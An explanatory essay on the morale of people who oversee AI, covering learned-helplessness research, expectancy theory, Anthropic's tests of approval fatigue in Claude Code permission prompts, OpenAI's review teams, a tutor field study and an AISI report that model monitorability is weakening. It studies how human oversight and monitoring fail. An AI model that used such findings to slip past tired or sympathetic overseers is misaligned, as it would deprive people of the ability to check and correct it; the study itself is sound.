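# How helplessness, sympathy and resentment change the work of people who oversee AI

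## What overseers of AI do and where their work can fail

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and can step in when something goes wrong. Companies rely on it to catch errors and misuse that technical safeguards miss, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses it classes as high-risk. Whether oversight works depends on the people doing it as well as on their tools and training. Overseers who feel that nothing they do will matter, admire the system, take its side or resent their managers may check the system differently from those who don't. Research on overseers has mostly concerned attention and the design of controls, as Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, and has largely overlooked how the work affects motivation.

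*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its behaviour requires it, to reduce the risks of using it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job, so a customer who happens to spot a chatbot's mistake is not an overseer. Overseers can intervene by correcting an output, stopping a process, flagging a case or passing it to somebody with more authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes.

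### Who the overseers are

Some overseers read what a system has already produced. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses automated tools to scan conversations for signs of planned violence and other breaches of its rules. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer investigation. The company bans offenders, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the reviewers as a small team with authority to ban accounts, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the volume. Their job has the same parts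 as other oversight work, though calling it AI oversight is a slight stretch because they judge the user at least as much as the model.

Other people read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, according to leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the company pays contractors to do this. Their work may change a later model, but it comes too late to affect the conversations they read.

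Some people oversee AI much more closely, by approving the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to require most users' permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they could still say no when a decision seemed worth their time.

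Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default on its individual and team plans. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product, so the gap between people and the automated check may be smaller for developers protecting their own machines, but these limitations less easily explain why refusals fell within sessions.

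Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before its public release, and report their findings to the developer. Even this work can become personal. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that outside testers whom OpenAI had given early access to a voice mode told it "I'll miss you". The remark is not evidence that they tested it carelessly.

### Approving or watching, live or later

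Participants at a 2025 research seminar, recorded in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), distinguished two kinds of oversight that people often confuse. A "human in the loop" has to approve an output before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" lets the system run and intervenes when something looks wrong.

Approving an AI's actions and watching it work affect morale very differently, because doing nothing has opposite effects in the two jobs. An approver who does nothing holds up the work, and the easiest way to get it moving is to click yes without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that after many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A watcher who does nothing lets the system carry on, and it may be a long time before anyone notices that the watching has stopped.

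Live review can prevent a harm but may leave the overseer only seconds to decide. Delayed review gives the overseer time to read, but the harm may already have happened. The permission requests in Claude Code are live, and OpenAI's reviewers work with some delay. Gaube and colleagues describe an even slower kind of oversight, in which developers study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and retrain it. An overseer who sees a problem in real time but cannot fix it may have to pass it to these developers and hope they fix it.

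Overseers can review every output or only a sample, and reviewing everything is not always more careful. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 82 test answers that an AI had graded, and 20 minutes to check the grades, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### What an effective overseer needs

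Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is any button in a workplace that ignores the overseer by default.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the system and the situation to recognize a risk and to know what would reduce it.
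- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Lack of sleep can remove this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

Powerlessness concerns causal power. Morale mainly affects self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues hold that people need motivation to form the right intentions and stick to them, and that exhaustion weakens self-control. These effects overlap with loss of knowledge, since a person who has stopped caring also stops keeping up with what the system is doing. These claims rest on arguments from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science rather than on measurements of overseers at work, so they can help identify where to look for damage but not how much there is.

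Helplessness is the belief that one's actions will not change the outcome, whether or not that is so. It differs from a lack of causal power, which is a fact about the job. A reviewer whose managers act on every flag but never tell her may conclude that flagging is pointless. Another may feel fully in charge of a stop button that somebody disconnected last year. Feedback would help the first reviewer, but it would not make the second reviewer's button work.

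Real and felt power seem to affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These are judgements about responsibility, so they don't show that such people check less carefully.

### From a fault to its correction

Oversight stops a fault only when four things happen in a row. The overseer looks at the right item, notices the fault, reports it, and somebody acts on the report. (Where the overseer can halt the system directly, the last two steps nearly merge: refusing a command is the report, and the software acts on it at once.)

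Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose that the overseer looks at a faulty item with a chance of 0.9, notices the fault with a chance of 0.8 after looking, reports it with a chance of 0.9 after noticing, and that managers act on a report with a chance of 0.9. The chance of stopping a fault is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58.

Out of 1,000 faults, the overseers look at 900, notice 720 and report 648, and managers stop 583. Each step seems to work well on its own, but more than four in ten faults get through.

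If overseers lose heart and report only half of the faults they notice, the chance of stopping a fault falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32%. They can still spot faults as well as before, so a manager who tested only that skill would find nothing wrong. Better training in spotting faults would not solve the problem, because even if every other step worked perfectly, oversight would still stop only half the faults.

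The example is more optimistic than real life in one respect, because it changes only one link. A person who has given up on reporting probably also looks less hard. If looking and noticing both fall to 0.7 while reporting stays at 0.5, the overall chance falls to about 22%. The links also affect one another over time, since people who see that their reports change nothing have less reason to write another.

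Oversight can fail even after staff notice a danger and report it. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The company did not contact the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for the failure to alert the police, as DW (2026) reported. This is a single case that became public because it ended in deaths, so it cannot show how often companies fail to act on staff warnings, or how many similar warnings would have led the police to people who posed no danger.

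It is often harder to tell which step failed. After a study of heavy ChatGPT users, safety researchers proposed that the chatbot nudge people in marathon sessions to take a break. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The cause could be timid reporting, reasonable doubt about weak evidence, or both. The cause is also unclear in Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands. A tester who approved one may not have read it, may have read it without seeing the danger, or may have seen the danger and approved it anyway because nothing real was at stake. The decline over a session suggests that testers stopped reading the commands, but doesn't prove it.

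### Telling faults apart and deciding to flag them

Two overseers can miss the same number of faults for quite different reasons. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faults from non-faults. The threshold is how much evidence the person wants before flagging something. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put it in terms of distance: sensitivity is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the threshold is where the overseer draws the line between them. (Their overseers were AI models, but the definitions come from older research on people.)

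Take three imaginary reviewers, each of whom reads 100 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones.

| Reviewer | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 |
| Ben | 60 | 10 |
| Carla | 60 | 40 |

By the standard calculation, Ana and Ben are equally good at telling dangerous conversations from harmless ones, but Ben wants more evidence before he flags anything. Carla catches as many dangerous conversations as Ben but wrongly flags four times as many harmless ones, because the two kinds look more alike to her. A manager who counted only the dangerous conversations caught would rate Ben and Carla the same. Training might help Carla, but it would do little for Ben, who may have learned that his supervisors dislike interruptions.

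Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this way of thinking to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that a system's design can shift people's thresholds without any visible change in their accuracy or their agreement with the AI. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is a limited measure because it counts only refusals of dangerous commands. Without the testers' refusals of harmless commands, nobody can work out whether they could not see the danger or needed very strong signs of it before refusing.

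Tiredness and wandering attention should mostly lower overseers' sensitivity to errors, while attitudes should mostly shift their threshold for intervening. Gaube and colleagues note that how overseers interpret evidence depends partly on the negative consequences they expect from a mistake or an intervention.

### Where four feelings could do their damage

Helplessness is likely to reduce reporting first, because a report is useful only if somebody acts on it, and an overseer who expects no action won't bother to write one. Overseers are then likely to search less for faults, since they have little reason to look for what they won't report. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, argues that people tolerate repetitive work when they feel some control over the result, and that they become less motivated and feel less responsible once that control seems gone.

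Admiration for the system affects earlier stages of oversight. An overseer who thinks the system is nearly always right may become complacent and check it less often than its risk of error warrants. Or the overseer may notice something odd but defer to the system, assuming it is right, which raises the threshold for intervening. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational to attend to other tasks when a system is reliable, but that this habit can become carelessness when nothing bad happens for a while.

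Sympathy here means concern for the system's supposed interests or feelings. It is likely to weaken reporting most. If an overseer has grown fond of a system and believes that flagging its behaviour will lead the developer to retrain it or shut it down, she has a motive to want stronger proof before she does so. She may also read doubtful behaviour charitably and so not count it as a fault.

Resentment, meaning anger at managers who seem unfair, careless or dishonest, should make people both check less and report less, because they withhold effort from an employer they think has not earned it. But ill feeling can also make people flag outputs more readily, particularly when they direct it at the AI. Hallsworth imagines professionals who have lost the interesting part of their work to an AI and who flag its output out of boredom, mischief or spite. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who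 overwrite outputs in order to feel needed. Such people might well catch more faults than a contented colleague. They would also raise many false alarms, and managers who learn to discount an overseer's flags will discount the correct ones too.

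## How a lack of control reduces effort

People work at a task partly because they expect the work to achieve something. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what happens when that expectation fails, first in dogs, then in students given impossible puzzles, and later in surveys of employees. Most of the results suggest that people and animals without control try less. But the effect looks much weaker in real jobs than in the laboratory, and the researchers who discovered the laboratory effect have changed their minds about its cause.

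### Learned helplessness

Dogs that had received electric shocks they could not avoid often failed a day later to escape shocks they could easily have avoided. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether the cause was the shocks themselves or the lack of control over them. They strapped dogs into a harness with a panel on each side of the head and gave them 64 shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Another eight received shocks of the same length, but their panels did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks in the harness. In this yoked design, the first two groups received the same shocks, so any later difference between them should come from control.

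The next day each dog went into a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed and the dog had ten seconds to jump the barrier before a shock came through the floor. If the dog jumped after the shock started, the shock stopped.

| Experience in the harness | Dogs that failed to escape on nine or more trials | Average failures per dog |
|---|---|---|
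| Could end the shocks | 0 of 8 | 2.63 |
| Could not end the shocks | 6 of 8 | 7.25 |
| No shocks | 1 of 8 | 2.25 |

Seligman and Maier argued that the dogs without control learned that pressing the panel had no effect, since a shock was just as likely to end if they didn't press it. A dog starts to act because it expects action to bring relief, so without that expectation it has no incentive to begin. These dogs typically stopped pressing their panels after about 30 shocks.

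Learning that they had no control also seemed to make it harder for the dogs to learn later that they did. Some of the passive dogs occasionally jumped the barrier, which ended the shock, but went back to enduring it on later trials. An overseer who has given up might make a similar mistake and treat the first report that managers act on as a fluke.

In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to jump the barrier before they went into the harness for shocks they could not stop. Back in the box, they escaped about as well as dogs that had received no shocks in the harness. While in the harness, they had also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs that had not first learned to escape. Nine other dogs first received uncontrollable shocks in the box, which did not protect them from helplessness, so familiarity with the box does not explain the result. Dogs that were already helpless could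 recover, but only after experimenters repeatedly made them perform the movement that ended the shock (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968, *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*).

Researchers soon found similar effects in people. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed some participants to a loud tone they could not stop and gave others problems that had no solution. Both experiences made people worse at escaping noise and solving anagrams, so the effect carried over from one kind of task to another. Hiroto (1974) found that beliefs mattered too, since participants became more helpless when told that success in the task depended on chance than when told it depended on skill.

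### Passivity as the default

One fact never fitted the original theory well. Dogs that rested for two days between the harness and the box escaped normally, which is odd if they had really learned that action was useless. (Dogs that failed in the box on the first day were a different matter. A week later, five of the six still failed on every trial.)

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. They now hold that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals learn they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, which comes mostly from male rats that could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Long series of shocks activate a small region of the brainstem, the dorsal raphe nucleus, and the serotonin it releases produces the passivity. If the rat can stop the shocks, part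 of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the brainstem region.

Researchers tested this by switching the prefrontal region off and on. When they switched it off, rats still turned the wheel and ended the shocks, but afterwards behaved as if they had had no control. When they activated it artificially, rats that had no control still escaped normally later. Control therefore protected the rats only when their brains registered it. Rats that experienced control in adolescence were still protected eight weeks later.

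Under the revised theory, a new overseer who is under heavy pressure and has never seen a report lead to anything already lacks protection against helplessness. The old theory treated helplessness as something learned, which a newcomer whose reports nobody has yet ignored has had no chance to do.

The evidence for the revision is not yet sufficient, according to *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary. And control did not protect female rats, even though they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. They relied on a brain system for habits instead of the one that tracks whether actions cause results. When researchers shifted them to the second system, control protected them too. Baratta and colleagues say that nobody knows whether people show a similar difference between the sexes.

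### Control and workload in ordinary jobs

Research on employees developed largely apart from the work on animals. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, Karasek (1979) classified jobs by how much they demand of workers and how much say workers have in how to meet those demands.

| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Little say** | Passive job | High-strain job |
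| **Much say** | Low-strain job | Active job |

A reviewer who has to handle a large number of flagged conversations under rigid rules has a high-strain job. Someone who occasionally approves a routine request, and has no influence over what the system does next, has a passive job.

Karasek tested the model on national surveys of working men in the United States and Sweden. He estimated that 43% of American men in the most strained tenth of jobs had severe symptoms of depression, against 17% in the least strained tenth. In Sweden the figures were 30% and 11%. Exhaustion followed the same pattern. Swedish men whose jobs became more strained between 1968 and 1974 tended to develop more symptoms, which suggests that the link doesn't exist just because unhappy people end up in bad jobs. The results also stayed about the same when outside experts rated how much skill the jobs required, which suggests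 that it isn't just a result of unhappy people describing their jobs more gloomily.

Passive jobs may matter more for oversight than stressful ones. Karasek linked passive jobs to learned helplessness and predicted that people in them would become less active and solve fewer problems in general. These workers were more often dissatisfied, but they showed no marked rise in exhaustion or depression. A company that surveyed its overseers for stress could therefore miss those who had largely stopped trying.

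The best-known part of Karasek's model is not well supported. It is the claim that heavy demands and low control together cause more strain than the sum of their separate effects, because control lets people cope with demands. Suppose heavy demands add 10 points to a worker's strain and low control adds 5. A worker with both problems would have 15 extra points if the effects simply add up, but might have 25 if they interact as Karasek proposed.

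Karasek found only moderate evidence of an interaction between job demands and control in his data on exhaustion and depression, but clearer evidence in his data on job dissatisfaction. The review *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010) described most research on the model as inconsistent. *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models of Job Demands* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Kim and Ryu, 2021) combined 77 samples with more than 141,000 people. It found that demands and control each had a weak to moderate relationship with strain, but that their interaction was negligible in almost all cases. According to *A Person-Centered Approach to the Job Demands–Control Model*, Karasek had said in 1989 that the interaction was not the model's main concern.

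*How Changes in Psychosocial Job Characteristics Impact Burnout in Nurses* points out that the distinction has practical consequences. If control cancelled the harm done by overwork, an employer could give workers more authority and leave their workload alone. But more authority helps only a little if the effects merely add up, because the overwork still does harm.

Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues also found that demands and control were more strongly related to psychological strain than to strain that shows in behaviour. These studies are therefore fairly good evidence that workers without control feel worse, but weaker evidence of what those workers then do, which makes it harder to predict from them how carefully people check AI.

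### Burnout and job performance

The psychologist Christina Maslach divides burnout into three parts: exhaustion, cynicism about the work, and inefficacy (a sense of achieving nothing). *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model by Maslach and Michael Leiter, which lists lack of control as one of six mismatches between people and their jobs that can lead to burnout. The others concern workload, reward, community, fairness and values.

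Inefficacy, the feeling of being bad at the job, is close to helplessness, but an overseer can have one without the other. A highly skilled reviewer may well feel helpless, believing that nobody acts on what they find.

Exhaustion is also a poor sign of powerlessness. *A meta-analytic examination of the correlates of the three dimensions* found that exhaustion is more closely related to a job's demands than to the resources it provides, and control is usually counted as a resource. An overseer with little to do and no influence may therefore not be tired.

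Toon Taris's 2006 review of burnout studies estimated a modest correlation of −0.22 between exhaustion and core job performance, using only studies that did not rely on workers' ratings of their own performance. If both follow a bell curve, about 43% of the more exhausted half of a workforce would perform above the median, compared with 57% of the less exhausted half. The estimate came from a handful of studies, and the evidence on cynicism and inefficacy, the other two parts of burnout, was inconclusive. The correlation also doesn't establish which causes which, since doing badly at a job can be exhausting.

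Studies in which workers rate both their burnout and their performance are easier to run but less reliable, because a person in a low mood may give gloomy answers to both sets of questions, which makes the link look stronger than it is. Surveys that ask about burnout and mistakes together can also count the same mistake several times, and they rely on respondents' guesses about its cause. Thimmaraju and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which 83% of IT security professionals said that they or somebody in their department had made errors due to burnout that led to security breaches. Ten people in one department could all have been reporting the same error.

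Self-report is an especially weak measure of oversight because overseers cannot report the faults they missed. A reviewer who skims every page may believe she catches nearly everything.

### Why an ignored report lowers the next effort

Expectancy theory, which the psychologist Victor Vroom proposed in 1964, gives a simple account of how ignored reports wear people down without any need for exhaustion or distress. It treats the effort a person will make as depending on three things multiplied together:

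chance that the effort succeeds × chance that success is rewarded × value of the reward.

Mira, an invented reviewer, has to decide whether to write up a suspicious output. Her effort succeeds if the output really is faulty. The reward is that managers fix the fault, which she values at 10 points. She counts the time and trouble of writing the report as a loss of 2 points. She uses her own record to estimate the chance that managers will act. They have acted on five of her ten reports so far, so she puts it at 50%.

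If Mira is 60% sure that an output is faulty and sees a 50% chance that managers will act on her report, the report is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 points to her. That outweighs the effort of writing it, so she writes it. Now suppose that managers ignore her next ten reports. They have then acted on five out of twenty, and her estimate of the chance that they will act drops to 25%. A report on the same suspicion is now worth 0.6 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.5 points, which is less than the effort is worth to her, so she doesn't write one.

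| Reports ignored since the first ten | Mira's estimate of the chance that managers act | How sure she must be before a report is worth writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 33% | 60% |
| 10 | 25% | 80% |
| 15 | 20% | 100% |

Mira is as good at spotting faults as before, but her threshold for reporting them has risen. After fifteen ignored reports, she thinks a report is worth the effort only if she is certain of the fault. After a sixteenth is ignored, she stops reporting ordinary faults altogether.

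She would still report a serious danger. If fixing it were worth 50 points to her, she would need to be only 20% sure, even after fifteen ignored reports. Managers would therefore keep receiving her warnings about serious dangers, but she would stop reporting doubtful and minor problems, some of which might have been early signs of something worse.

Once Mira stops writing reports, her estimate stops changing. If a new manager acted on four reports out of five, she would not find out. The dogs in the box were stuck in much the same way, since a dog that never jumps can't learn that jumping works. Mira's estimate would have fallen just as far if managers had acted on all fifteen reports without telling her.

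People don't really do this arithmetic, and they also report faults for reasons that don't depend on what managers do, such as a sense of duty or a wish to have their warning on record. If the satisfaction of doing her duty were worth 1 point to Mira, it would offset half the points she loses by making a report. After fifteen ignored reports, she would then need to be only 50% sure before reporting, which is still well above the 20% she would have needed at the start with the same sense of duty. A sense of duty would therefore slow the decline but not prevent it.

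### Accurate and exaggerated powerlessness

Mira comes to believe that managers act on 20% of her reports. Her feeling of powerlessness is accurate if that figure is right, but exaggerated if they actually act on 60%. She behaves the same way in both cases, so the only way to tell which is true is to compare her estimate with the managers' records. Feedback alone can correct her belief only if it is exaggerated.

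The powerlessness that AI overseers feel is partly justified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) draws on the institute's own tests of leading models and reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The results mainly concern AI monitors that review another model's actions and written reasoning, but people who rely on these monitors or read the same material will also have less evidence to work with.

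Time is another real limit. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time to study models before release. This is the testers' own account, but deadlines are fairly objective, and a tester who says two days are too few for two weeks of work does not have a distorted outlook.

In expectancy theory, motivation depends on the chance that effort will succeed multiplied by the chance that success will be rewarded. Harder monitoring work and shorter deadlines lower the first chance, and indifferent managers lower the second. An overseer may therefore give up for either reason, and better tools will do little to motivate someone whose findings nobody reads.

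An accurate belief that checking has become harder can also grow into an exaggerated belief that it is pointless. Suppose changes in a model cut a careful reader's chance of catching a certain kind of fault from 80% to 50%. A reader who decides that checking is pointless, and stops, reduces that chance to zero. Monitoring can still be worth doing when it has become harder, and AISI continues to treat it as a core part of safety. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, describes more generally how people who have learned from past failures that their efforts don't work may fail to see that a new effort would. Hiroto's experiment suggests that what people are told can have a similar effect, so a manager who keeps telling reviewers that nobody can really understand these models may discourage them more than the facts warrant.

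### From dogs and puzzles to skilled staff

A trained reviewer is very different from a dog in a harness, and some parts of the theory apply to reviewers better than others. The original explanation transfers fairly easily, since it requires only that an overseer acts because she expects action to help, and that experience can destroy this expectation. The revised explanation is harder to transfer because it attributes passivity to prolonged exposure to something unpleasant, such as a long series of shocks. Having a report ignored is annoying, but much milder. Reviewers who spend their days reading about violence and suicide are closer to the animals' situation than those who check an AI's code. For most overseers, expectancy theory is probably a better guide than neuroscience research on rats.

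Unlike the dogs, skilled staff can also complain to somebody more senior, ask a colleague to back them up, or resign. Most will have had years of success in education and earlier jobs, which should partly protect them if people resemble Seligman and Maier's dogs. Even in the harsh conditions of 1967, two of the eight dogs without control went on to escape in the box. The experiments on people were short and used tasks that did not matter in the participants' lives.

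But in some ways the problem may be worse for overseers than for the dogs in the laboratory. The dogs went through one session of shocks, whereas an overseer may file reports for months without getting a response, and each new disappointment can renew the effect before it fades. The dogs were also trying to end their own pain. Overseers mostly protect other people, so they often feel no consequences when they stop trying.

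A rival theory predicts that losing control increases effort, at least at first. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel that something threatens their freedom or control become more motivated to get it back, which he called reactance. On this view, an overseer whose report gets no response will write a longer one and copy in her manager's manager. Her threshold for flagging problems will also fall, so she will catch more faults and raise more false alarms.

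Camille Wortman and Brehm tried to reconcile the two theories in 1975. They argued that people who expect to have control resist when they first lose it, and become helpless only after repeated failures convince them that it is gone. Susan Roth and Larry Kubal reported results consistent with this argument the same year. In their study, a small number of unsolvable problems improved people's performance on a later task, while a larger number made it worse when people believed the task was important.

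If the combined theory is right, experienced overseers should push back hardest when managers first start to ignore them, because they expect to be listened to. People who never expected any influence should give up sooner. One could test this by counting each overseer's flags in the weeks after managers start to ignore them. A theory of helplessness alone predicts a steady decline, while the combined theory predicts a rise and then a fall. A manager who saw only the totals might attribute the rise to a difficult employee and the fall to an improvement in the AI.

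## What studies of people reviewing AI have found

If low morale makes overseers miss more faults, it probably does so by making them check less carefully. Testing this on people who review AI requires measuring their morale, how carefully they check and which faults they miss. Most researchers have measured only one or two of these.

Combining separate studies doesn't fill the gap. If one study found a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers' morale and how much they read, and another found 0.5 between how much they read and how many faults they catch, the correlation between morale and faults caught could still be anything from −0.5 to 1. For instance, disheartened reviewers might read less but also trust the system less, and so catch more faults than cheerful colleagues who read everything but trust the system more.

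### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Most research on overseers' working lives consists of short laboratory studies or theory. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, instead followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. (They mention two other studies of real workplaces, a year-long one in cancer radiotherapy and a set of interviews with software developers, but both looked at fewer aspects of the work.)

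The 159 students on the course worked through weekly exercises with an AI learning assistant. The tutors, advanced students themselves, held classes and marked homework as usual. They also had to read anonymized conversations between students and the assistant, pick out undesirable behaviour, and write feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors skipped most of the assistant's 2,493 interactions with students.

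For the first eight weeks, the tutors' feedback had no effect on the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check how good the feedback was before letting it change what students saw. The researchers used the feedback to rewrite the assistant's standing instructions only once, in week 9, after summarizing its recurring themes.

One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings and took notes without joining in. After weeks 6 and 12, the tutors attended a one-hour workshop, where they wrote down their experiences alone and then sorted them into themes in groups of four. They also filled in four questionnaires. None of the researchers helped run the course, which probably made it easier for the tutors to complain.

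The researchers organized their findings around five features of good oversight work. In their earlier design workshops, Faas and colleagues had adapted these from SMART, a general model of job design named after the features' initials.

| Feature | What it means for an overseer | What the tutors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work uses varied skills and seems worthwhile | Repetitive, with occasional meaningful moments |
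| Mastery | The overseer understands the AI and the job, and gets feedback on performance | Unclear goal and unclear effect |
| Autonomous | The overseer has a say in how and when to do the work | Enough freedom |
| Relational | The work connects the overseer with colleagues and the people it affects | Little contact with students or, at first, with one another |
| Tolerable | The load is manageable and does not clash with the AI's role | Manageable, but perhaps not worth the effort |

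The job was comfortable by Karasek's measures, with modest demands and plenty of say in how to do it, but the tutors doubted that the work achieved anything. Control over how to review a conversation is different from influence over the assistant, and a survey that measured only the first would have missed their main complaint.

In the first workshop, seven of the eight tutors were unsure whether their feedback did anything, and six complained that the task was repetitive. One objected that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because tutors are there to help students. In the first weekly meetings, the tutors had seemed to think improving the assistant was worthwhile, but they mentioned the task less and less as the course went on.

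The work could also be satisfying. One tutor described giving feedback on the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit", and another expected the task to feel better if they could see it change the assistant. Both remarks fit expectancy theory.

### What the new interface improved

In week 9 the researchers also added five features to the software that the tutors used.

| Change | How the tutors responded |
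|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Seven of the eight valued the control it gave them |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community; some had already been sharing conversations privately |
| An inbox with comments on their feedback | One tutor valued the comments but wanted them more often |
| A button to save conversations for later | They discussed it little, though one used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
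| Messages to students, who could not reply | Some used them to intervene more directly, and one used them to give the AI feedback |
| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | At least one tutor noticed the difference, but they wanted continuing changes |

The tutors' ratings of their own mastery had mostly stagnated or fallen between weeks 5 and 9. After the changes, the ratings rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But all eight raised doubts about their impact in the second workshop, compared with seven in the first.

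The wording of the questionnaire may explain why mastery rose while the doubt remained. The three mastery questions were about whether the task had clear goals, whether it gave tutors information about their performance, and whether colleagues gave them feedback. A tutor who received comments in an inbox could give higher ratings without knowing whether the assistant had changed. The question closest to that issue was whether the results of the task were likely to affect other people's lives, but it counted towards the relational score, which fell or stayed the same for all but one tutor. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing conversations had made the tutors more aware of how little contact the task offered, but continuing doubt about their influence might also have kept the score low.

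### Why the tutors still doubted their impact

The assistant changed only once, about three weeks before the study ended. The researchers had also merged feedback from eight people into a single set of instructions, so a tutor could not easily trace a comment to its result. One tutor said the impact was "not always so visible", and another asked whether the reviews would really help improve the AI.

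The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. If one tutor wants shorter hints and another wants longer ones, no update can satisfy both. Software can show tutors where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for the decision.

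The tutors were largely right to feel powerless. Their feedback had no effect for eight weeks, then one delayed effect. Better displays could have made this clearer but could not have given them more influence. Faas and colleagues conclude that when overseers' interventions don't visibly change the system, their lack of a sense of impact is a fault in the oversight, not the interface.

Several tutors liked what they learned from the assistant's conversations with students, and this satisfaction did not depend on changing the assistant. Some used what they learned to reflect on their own teaching. Faas and colleagues warn that tutors who learn from the assistant may come to judge it by standards they picked up from it.

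### What the tutor study measured

The study is good evidence of how these eight people felt, but much weaker evidence of how they behaved. One tutor eventually did not want to read any more, but nobody measured whether the tutors read less carefully as the weeks passed. The study also has no data on missed faults, and could hardly have collected any, because nobody had defined what counted as a fault.

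The new interface's filter let tutors concentrate on the conversations they found most interesting, which makes it hard to tell whether the interface improved oversight. The filter helped if interesting conversations contain more mistakes, but if the assistant's mistakes are often dull, the tutors may have enjoyed the work more while catching fewer of them.

There was no comparison group, and all six changes were introduced together, so the study can't establish which of them mattered. Tutors were also students, and having more work of their own by the end of the course may have affected their answers. In the workshops they called the oversight task a chore, but their questionnaire ratings showed no clear difference between how stimulating they found it and how stimulating they found tutoring. People who discuss a dull task in a group may encourage one another to complain, but eight sets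 of ratings are too few to establish whether the tutors found oversight less stimulating than tutoring.

### Feelings after twenty minutes

Negative feelings can appear long before reviewers have had time to burn out. In workshops in 2025, Faas and colleagues had twelve experienced graders, who were psychologists and computer scientists, check an AI's grading of student tests. Asked to describe the work after 20 minutes, some said they felt useless, and others said it made them feel lazy, bored or tired. Participants in every group felt unsupported by the AI.

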